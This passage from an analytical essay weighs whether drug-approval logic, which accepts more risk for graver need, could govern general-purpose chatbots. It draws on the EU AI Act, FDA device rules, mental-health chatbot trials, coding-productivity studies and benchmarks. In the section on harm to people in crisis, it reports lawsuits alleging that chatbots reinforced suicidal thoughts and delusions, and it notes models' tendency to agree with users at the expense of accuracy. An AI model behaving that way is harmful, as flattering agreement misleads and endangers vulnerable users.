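Setting the limit by the average gives 9.6 deaths per million, where total benefits equal total losses. High-stakes conversations supply about 86 per cent of the benefits but account for only 12 per cent of the deaths. The average is fair if all users bring the same mix of tasks, because the person who takes a risk to get a limerick also benefits when she asks about her mother's stroke. It is unfair to someone who asks only for limericks, because he faces 200 times the risk that his use justifies while other people get the benefit.

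The average also changes after approval, because usage changes. In Anthropic's June data, personal use made up about 35 per cent of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people asked for fewer slide decks and more emotional support, investment advice and help with medical questions. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026 while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent, partly because of student holidays and an influx of casual users. If the high-stakes share in the table fell from 12 to 6 per cent and the other classes grew in proportion, the limit would drop from 9.6 to 5.6 deaths per million, and an unchanged model that was acceptable in the autumn could fail in the spring.

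If the regulator set the limit by the most trivial use, it would allow 0.05 deaths per million conversations, or one in 21 million. Every user's own task would then justify the risk they take. But this is like holding a cancer drug to the safety standard for a headache pill. The regulator would have to refuse a model that caused one death per million conversations, even though the benefits of those conversations would be worth 9.6 lives.

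All three methods fail because they apply one figure to tasks whose break-even risks differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A model that causes 9.6 deaths per million conversations does as much harm as good if people can use it for everything. If they can use it only for the high-stakes tasks, those 120,000 conversations result in about 1.2 deaths and benefits worth 8.2 lives. Drug regulators limit use in this way by approving a medicine for one indication and not for another.

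### Approving uses and regulating models

The assumption that every task carries the same risk is also wrong. Whether a risk comes from a particular use or from the model itself affects what a regulator should approve. A wrong drug dose can kill, so giving medical advice carries a risk that writing limericks doesn't. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, that risk remains even if millions of other people use the model harmlessly.

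The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the two kinds of risk separately. One set of rules applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and assess whether it meets the requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses the company does this assessment itself, so no regulator has the veto that Carpenter and Ezell treat as essential to approval.

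A separate set of rules applies to general-purpose models, whatever their use. Developers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice covers how developers decide what risk is acceptable.

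The Act's rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to start on that second date, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Until those duties apply, the half of the Act that resembles approval by indication has little force.

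Even once it applies, the Act will not be a severity rule, because it imposes stricter duties where a bad system could do more damage but makes almost no allowance for need. The closest it comes is Article 46, which lets national authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's life and health. Like Europe's conditional licence for medicines, this permits earlier use in urgent cases but still requires the supplier to complete the assessment.

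### Off-label use without a doctor

Approval by use works only if people mostly keep to the approved uses. Off-label prescribing, for uses that weren't approved, is common in medicine, but several things limit it. The doctor knows the patient and may be sued for a careless choice. Insurers can refuse to pay. The manufacturer generally can't advertise the drug for an unapproved use, so a company that wants to sell to a new group of patients has a reason to run trials and apply again, as the makers of natalizumab did for Crohn's disease. Carpenter and Ezell credit the prescribing profession and liability law with regulating medicines after approval, and they judged in 2024 that the equivalent structures for AI were at an early stage.

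A chatbot's user chooses the task, and nobody with training checks the choice. The AI Act covers part of this gap. Under the Act, a system's classification depends on the purpose its supplier gives in its instructions and advertising, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to screen job applicants. A business that uses it for that purpose takes on the supplier's duties. But the Act's obligations for users don't apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, and by OpenAI's figures nearly 63 per cent of messages from individual accounts are unrelated to work.

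Personal use has also shifted towards more sensitive subjects. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), health was participants' most common use of the chatbot, at 10.1 per cent of conversations, and mental health accounted for 5.7 per cent. The share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the share about programming was about half as large. Ma and colleagues found a sharper change among Australians in a public dataset. Self-expression made up less than 10 per cent of their conversations in most months of 2023 and 2024, and 60 per cent in June 2025. These users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so part of the change may reflect who joined.

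Developers could try to do the doctor's sorting with software. They already use automated classifiers to produce the usage figures, and the same classifiers could detect medical questions and apply stricter rules to them. But the usage studies show that this sorting is rough. When Ma and colleagues had a language model match work conversations to a standard list of work activities, "unclear" was the largest category, at 18.7 per cent. When they sorted conversations about Australia into subjects such as housing or healthcare, the model's labels agreed with a human's at 0.715, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for a survey, where errors partly cancel out. In an approval system, each error would either turn away someone with a legitimate need or let an unapproved use through, and users who were refused could reword the question. Developers can instead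 check who the user is, which may suit a few dangerous capabilities but is impractical for the everyday questions of a billion people.

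## Medical and mental-health chatbots as a test of the rule

Medicine is the one field where a regulator that applies the severity rule already deals with general-purpose AI. Some companies want to sell chatbots as treatments for depression, and the FDA can ask them, as it asks any manufacturer, what the product is for, whom it helps and what harm it does. Many more people describe their symptoms or despair to a general chatbot that no regulator has approved for any use.

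### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software can be a device. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that this depends on intended use, meaning that software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention largely from the company's labelling and advertising, though the product's design can also count. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably escape regulation, but if it also suggested diagnoses, the FDA could regulate that function.

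The FDA requires device makers to show a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", with more proof for riskier devices. High-risk devices need robust clinical evidence, but moderate-risk ones that closely resemble a device already on sale often need no clinical trial. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2 per cent of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Few medical AI products therefore have the measured benefit that the severity rule assumes for drugs.

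Two exemptions narrow the FDA's reach. The general wellness exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and makes no claim about disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software that counts as a device. In 2022 it extended this leniency to certain psychiatric tools, such as symptom trackers and programs that help patients practise coping skills (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026, *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*). An app that offers help with stress can be exempt, but not one that offers to treat depression.

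Congress created the clinical decision support exemption in 2016 for software that advises health professionals. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that the software supports clinical judgment without replacing it. The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026. One change lets software remain exempt when it gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version treated such software as a device.

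The FDA doesn't regulate a general chatbot that someone uses as a therapist, because its developer sells it as an assistant for all purposes and makes no medical claim, so it isn't a device under the intended-use test. It also doesn't have to meet the conditions of either exemption. Wellness products must be low-risk, and decision-support software must explain its recommendations to a professional. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that the product wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Using it as a doctor is like using a drug off-label, except that the chatbot has no approved label.

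These rules give companies a reason to claim less. A company that says its chatbot treats depression has to prove it, while a company that calls a similar chatbot a wellness companion may not have to. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers deliberately avoid medical claims for this reason, and that consumers may not realise the FDA hasn't reviewed such products.

The FDA's latest statement leaves this gap open. On 18 August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asked for comments by 19 October and set no policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper doesn't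 say which generative AI functions count as devices, but it does say that a company building a device on someone else's model must evaluate the finished device, not the model itself. The model's developer could voluntarily send the FDA information about the model, and device makers could cite that information in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA would thus approve uses one at a time, and people could still consult the same model directly.

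The paper ranks risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the second measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. A chatbot can move along the first scale during a conversation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that the FDA is considering how to assess chats that begin with information and end by directing the patient to act, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference. On the second scale, graver illness generally means more scrutiny, but the severity rule would also count it as a reason to accept more risk.

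### The FDA's committee on AI therapists

The FDA had put the hardest version of the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 6 November 2025. The discussion questions (FDA, 2025) described an imaginary chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates a human therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to adults aged 22 or over who had major depressive disorder and weren't in therapy. The patient in the example cried intermittently under growing stress and had consistently refused therapy. The FDA asked about the product's likely benefits and risks, the evidence that should be required before approval, and the monitoring that should be done afterward.

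The FDA then changed the imaginary product step by step. First, the company would sell it without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, which removes the doctor who controls access. Next, the chatbot would make the diagnosis itself, which removes any independent confirmation that the user is ill. Then it would treat several conditions related to sadness, in users who might have no illness at all, so it would no longer have a clearly defined indication. Finally, the FDA asked about extending it to children and adolescents. With these changes, the device looks much like a general chatbot.

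The case for approving such a product rests on unmet need. The FDA began its questions by stating that the United States has a mental health crisis and too few providers. Nearly 58 million American adults have had a diagnosis of mental illness, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The committee agreed that a chatbot could give people earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural and other under-served areas. RAPS, the regulatory professionals' society, reported that some members also saw it as interim support for patients waiting to see a clinician.

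Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the premise, asking why people with such serious diagnoses were refusing standard care and objecting to filling poorly defined gaps with substitutes. Drug regulators find an unmet need where no adequate treatment exists, but depression has effective treatments, including drugs and psychotherapy. The imaginary patient has been offered one and declined it. But someone who lives hours from the nearest therapist, or can't pay for one, may have no alternative to the chatbot. If regulators counted lack of access as unmet need, the severity rule would favour the chatbot for her, but only if it worked and only while she had no other help.

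FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records members' concern that a chatbot can invent facts or miss cues that a human therapist would catch. They also worried that patients might get worse, harm themselves, or form an unhealthy attachment to a machine they treat as a person. The committee wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing, partly to rule out physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms worsened. It also wanted trials of substantial length, run by independent investigators. According to Law360, members asked for studies to quantify the risk of suicide and other harm, and were most comfortable with the prescription version for adults.

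The committee was more comfortable with nonprescription versions for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. That reverses the usual order under the severity rule, since patients with severe depression have more to gain. The members were probably responding to the risk of leaving a severely ill person alone with the product. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the hearing that the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed, because the categories overlap and vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

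The FDA's *Brief Summary* (2025), a fuller record of the meeting, also sets out the opposing case. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that his company's app Ash, which offers support with stress and relationships, showed that wellness products could help people at low risk under existing rules. The committee's chair excluded general-purpose tools from the meeting's scope at the start, but several speakers discussed them anyway because many people already use them for support. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health by then, and Tobey and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this was still so. At least two such products had, however, received "breakthrough" designation, which speeds review of devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. This designation is the closest thing device law has to the severity rule, but a company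 that receives it must still prove its case for authorisation.

### Evidence that medical chatbots help

The best evidence for an AI therapist comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built over several years. The models they first trained, on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. They then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a well-tested method that helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour.

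*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., NEJM AI, 2025) assigned 210 adults to either four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, average scores on a symptom questionnaire among those with depression had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. The differences were 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

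People on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing and may put off seeking other help, so comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective than it is. The FDA's committee also thought that waiting lists might not be ideal controls for studies of AI therapists. In the trial, Therabot did better than no immediate treatment. That is the comparison that matters for people without access to care, but it gives little evidence of how Therabot compares with a therapist.

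The trial was also too small and too closely supervised to measure rare harms. Staff reviewed the conversations, stepped in 15 times because of concerns about participants' safety and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, among others. If the chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 500, the chance of seeing no case among the 106 people who used it would be (0.998)^106, or about 81 per cent, even without the exclusions and supervision.

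A study in Nairobi tested a different arrangement, in which the AI advises a clinician. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. It checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it had found a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewing records from the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The study estimated that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

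The study didn't establish that fewer errors made patients healthier. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The error rate is a sensible surrogate endpoint, since fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The Penda tool satisfies more of the severity rule's conditions than a consumer chatbot does, because it has a defined use, it serves patients whose clinicians are overstretched, and a trained person decides what to do with its advice.

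Without that trained person, much of the benefit can disappear. Bean and colleagues (2026), in Nature Medicine, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be involved and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group, partly because they left out details the model needed or didn't act on what it told them. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the trial, which included GPT-4o, and may ask better questions. But the result shows why a regulator can't infer benefit to patients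 from a model's exam scores.

### Harm to people in crisis

Families have begun suing over deaths that followed long exchanges with chatbots. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, the day the FDA's committee met. Four concerned suicides, and the others alleged that ChatGPT had caused or deepened delusions and other psychological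 harm.

These are allegations, and a settlement isn't a finding of fault. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two academics who spoke at the FDA hearing, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, said their research had found particularly unsafe replies to prompts about suicide and delusions. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described a likely cause of such replies, which is the models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This tendency may be dangerous to someone who believes that his family is plotting against him, though it is mostly harmless to someone choosing a paint colour.

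OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed. Some may have had no one else to talk to at that hour.

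Lawsuits can't supply the missing number. The brain infection linked to natalizumab is otherwise so rare that two cases were enough to suspend the drug. But suicide is common even without chatbots, and people already at risk may be more likely to use them, so a death after a conversation doesn't show that the conversation contributed to it. Showing that requires comparing people who have the chatbot with people who don't. If 1 in 500 severely ill people would attempt suicide during a trial without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, the trial would need about 11,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas the Therabot trial had 210 people in total.

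Drug regulators have dealt with this difficulty before. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those on the drugs developed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA required its strongest warning on the label and left the drugs on sale. It could do this because drug companies had already run placebo-controlled trials, which developers of general chatbots have no duty to run.

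### Severity on both sides of the balance

The severity rule works best when a more severe illness increases the need for treatment without making the treatment more dangerous. Natalizumab came close to this, because doctors could estimate a patient's risk of the brain infection separately from how disabling the multiple sclerosis was. With an AI therapist, the same despair or delusion that gives a user the most to gain may also make a bad reply more likely and more harmful.

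An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the rule. Suppose a year with a chatbot gives a mildly distressed person 0.01 QALYs, or nearly four days of healthy life, and gives a severely depressed person 0.05 QALYs. Suppose that without the chatbot, the mildly distressed person can expect 40 QALYs and the severely depressed person 30.

| User | Gain (QALYs) | Break-even risk of death | Assumed added risk of death |
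|---|---|---|---|
| Mild distress, alone | 0.01 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Severe depression, alone | 0.05 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 300 |
| Severe depression, clinician checking regularly | 0.05 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the chatbot added the same risk for everyone, say 1 in 1,000, the severity rule would imply that only the severely depressed person should use it. In the table, the severely ill user can accept nearly seven times as much risk as the mildly distressed one but faces more than 300 times as much, so the chatbot is worth using for mild distress and too dangerous for severe depression. Supervision reverses the answer again, in favor of the severely depressed user. The committee's preferences fit this pattern, since it favored mild cases if patients would use the chatbot alone and a prescription if the diagnosis was serious.

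Nobody knows the true figures. If a chatbot persuaded people in crisis to call for help, its added risk would be negative, and the case for giving it to the most severely ill would be overwhelming. Two companies' chatbots, or two versions of the same one, might fall on opposite sides of the line. To apply the severity rule, a regulator would need to know the risk at each level of severity. That means including very ill people in trials, under close supervision, though most developers would prefer to exclude them.

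Severe illness also weakens the FDA's 1988 appeal to patients' willingness to accept risk. Someone in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh a chatbot's risks, and the chatbot may make this harder by agreeing with him.

### The reform proposals of 2026

The idea closest to the severity rule appears in the FDA's August paper. The agency's device centre is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks if monitoring after release is strong (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*). Accelerated approval makes a similar trade for drugs, but only for serious illness. The FDA's reason here is that nobody can test every input a generative device might receive, so the trade could extend to a device for a trivial complaint as readily as to one for a grave illness. Lenz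 (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier device guidance already allowed something similar and that, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do it.

According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a device would be evaluated before release in stages resembling a doctor's training, with a "board exam" of benchmark tests followed by a clinical check on its real-world performance. The FDA suggests comparing some devices with a median clinician. Under the severity rule, a regulator would also consider the patient's alternatives, because a chatbot somewhat worse than the median therapist could still help a person who has no therapist. It could also harm someone who gives up a good therapist to use it. A regulator could approve it for the first person and refuse it for the second only if someone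 controlled access to it.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate regime for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his argument that Congress should regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices. These centres know their patients and have specialists to supervise the software, so they could limit an uncertain tool to the patients who most need it. In 2025, Gottlieb had argued for a wider decision support exemption while he was a partner in a venture capital firm and a director of Tempus AI, a health technology company, as Healthcare Dive noted. His 2026 proposal offers little to people without access to an academic medical centre.

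The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted policies in June that treat AI as an assistive tool and require physicians to oversee it (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). In August it called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. Physician oversight would preserve the control over access that the severity rule needs. But the unmet-need argument is strongest for patients who have no physician, and a rule that always required one would withhold the chatbot from them. The association's members also have a professional interest in remaining indispensable, though that doesn't make them wrong about the danger.

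In Britain, a commission set up by the medicines regulator to review AI in healthcare has proposed provisional licences. Yesil (2026), in *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, compares them to a learner driver's plates. An AI system would first be used in real clinics under strict limits, and monitoring would continue for as long as it was used. The licence resembles Europe's conditional authorisation for medicines, but without the requirement that the disease be serious. Yesil, a doctor who writes on medical AI, warns that the monitoring would fall to hospitals that lack the staff and computer systems for it. If so, the regulator would accept uncertainty at the start without getting the evidence meant to resolve it.

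None of the four proposals would clearly cover a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims. Tobey and colleagues describe steps that other authorities have taken in this area: a Federal Trade Commission study of companion chatbots, warnings to AI companies from state attorneys general, and state laws that restrict how companies market and deploy mental-health and companion bots. None of those state laws specifically requires a company to test its chatbot before release.

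## What evidence of benefit would justify extra risk

Drug regulators accept extra risk only for a benefit that trials have shown, or that the evidence makes reasonably likely, in a specific condition. Craven (2025) reports in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* that the legal scholar Patricia Zettler and her colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that no risk is acceptable for an ineffective drug. Their examples included thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. The FDA later approved it for leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and Zettler's group thought the agency probably would not have done so if it had judged drugs on safety alone.

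A developer who wants similar leeway for a general-purpose model would have to show whom the model helps and how much better off those people are than they would be without it.

### No agreed meaning of efficacy

The AI Now Institute, a research institute often critical of the AI industry, summarised a discussion among about two dozen doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, journalists and former officials in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024). The memo criticised a "lack of consensus on what counts as efficacy" and said that policymakers had concentrated on harms without asking whether AI products work. It found no clear evidence of the specific benefits that a regulator would have to weigh against those harms.

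The AI Now Institute compared measuring AI's benefits with medicine, where regulators also argue about what to measure but can settle on an endpoint and test whether the drug meets it. Companies that make general-purpose AI seldom make a claim specific enough to test. They may promise to make people more productive, for example, without specifying which people, at what tasks, or compared with what. AI Now wanted developers to state the problem their system addresses and the benefit it offers, and it warned against measuring that benefit only by profit or growth. It also pointed out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on other people, so a system can work well for its users and badly for the people it is used on.

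The memo concluded that FDA-style tests suit finished applications better than the models underneath them, because only an application has a specific use to judge it by. That reasoning does not cover a chatbot that its developer sells as an assistant for everything, which is an application without a specific use.

The complaint about missing evidence is somewhat dated, because researchers have since measured in detail how AI affects programmers' work. But their results depend so heavily on which outcome they measure that AI Now's point about efficacy still holds.

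### The baseline is the model people already have

A drug company can't claim an unmet need if a good treatment already exists, and the same should apply to AI. Suppose someone with 40 QALYs ahead gains 0.10 from the model she uses now and would gain 0.11 from its successor. The successor's break-even risk is about 0.27 per cent compared with having no AI, but about 0.025 per cent compared with her current model, because it adds only 0.01 QALYs. A developer who counts the full 0.11 as the successor's benefit overstates the acceptable risk elevenfold.

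The same baseline applies to the risk. If the old model already poses some danger and the new one replaces it, only the additional danger counts against the new one. This is fair as long as the old model was acceptable. In medicine, the comparison is usually with a treatment that regulators have already approved. But neither the FDA nor the EU has approved today's general-purpose models for particular uses, so a regulator who took them as the baseline would be accepting their risks without having weighed them.

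The gain over existing models also differs between people. A new model that barely improves on the old one in English may be far better in a language that earlier models handled badly, and someone who couldn't afford the old model gains much more from a free new one. A developer could legitimately claim that such a group has an unmet need, but it would have to measure the gain in that group.

### What researchers have measured in software

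Software is the best place to look for the benefits of AI, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

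Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same month. Their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 per cent instead of about 42 per cent, and neither lower figure was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

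He and colleagues checked whether developers were gaming the target and found little sign of it. The typical pull request grew larger, and features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. But the share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent as automated review took over. They acknowledge that none of their checks measured the value of the extra code.

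In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. There were three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

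| Outcome | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so more AI output adds little unless people do more of this work too. They also found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.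 The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the gain.

An earlier estimate, from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), is much smaller. The paper traced AI-written Python code by 160,000 developers and attributed a 3.6 per cent rise in quarterly output to that code. Some of the difference reflects older tools and a different method, but it also shows how much the estimated benefit of AI for programmers depends on who measures it.

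Evidence for other kinds of work is thinner and mostly self-reported. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations had since rolled AI out widely. Profit may lag, since companies also took years to reorganise around computers. But feeling productive is weak evidence. He and colleagues cite early studies of code completion in which developers liked the tools but output barely changed.

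None of these studies isolates what a new model adds to the previous one. He and colleagues tried to do this using three Claude models released during their study, the last two of which were big advances according to programmers and benchmark results. They couldn't separate the effect of any release from the general rise in AI use. When they inserted a fake release in August 2025, a month without a launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If the added benefit of a new model can't be measured in one of the best-documented settings available, a regulator can't simply assume it elsewhere.

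### A contested discovery

Developers often justify new models by what they might do for science. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, consisting of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA next to a repeating pattern of DNA sequences. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists adapted to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. Anthropic said that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

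Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's researchers haven't shown that it can edit genes, and they hadn't published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, others had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed credit for noticing the pattern beside it.

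Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. His group hadn't published, but it had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He suggested that Anthropic might have trained later models on these findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied this, saying that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

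Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, the benefit is hard to measure. Mestre's group would presumably have published eventually, so the gain may be learning about a system of unknown function a few months sooner. Anthropic's scientists also made the discovery in their own laboratory, so it shows what a model can do when experts use it but provides little evidence of the benefit of selling that model to the public.

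### Which gains reach people in grave need

The coding studies give almost no support for accepting extra risk under the severity rule. The gains they measured go to developers and their employers. Any benefit to sick or destitute people would come through the software those developers write, and the studies did not measure its value. A hospital may well run better programs because of AI, but in that case a regulator should ask for the hospital's results.

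A gene editor based on a viral system found by an AI model could enormously help a person with an incurable genetic disease, but only if the system edits genes, someone can make it work safely in human cells, and the resulting treatment passes its trials. If each step had a one in five chance of success, the patient would have a 1 in 125 chance of getting a treatment, and it would arrive years after the model had gone out of use. Drug regulators can already accept more risk for that patient by applying the severity rule to the treatment once it exists.

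The trials of medical chatbots come closer to the evidence needed, because their participants had real symptoms or were seeing overstretched clinicians. But they tested particular products under supervision, so they can't justify extra risk from a general-purpose model that also does unrelated work such as writing advertisements.

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Instead of evidence about people, developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint, so it matters only if it predicts something people care about.

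Cancer researchers test a surrogate by checking, across many trials, whether the drugs that most improve the surrogate also most improve survival. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that the link is only weak to moderate for common surrogates. An equivalent test for AI would compare each model's improvement on a benchmark with its effect on outcomes such as correct diagnoses or finished software, across a series of model releases. The study by Demirer and colleagues does something similar by following three generations of coding tools through to software releases. A regulator who had accepted lines of code as a surrogate would have expected a seventeenfold gain, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models scored highly when tested alone, but the people who used them did no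 better than those who did not.

A benchmark could still serve as a surrogate and meet the "reasonably likely" standard of accelerated approval for one use at a time. For example, a test of reading X-rays might predict fewer missed fractures if earlier versions of the software had shown that link in hospitals. A general intelligence score has no comparable link to any particular person's need. Even a good surrogate would only allow earlier approval, and the company would still have to complete the trial.

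### When confirmation comes late

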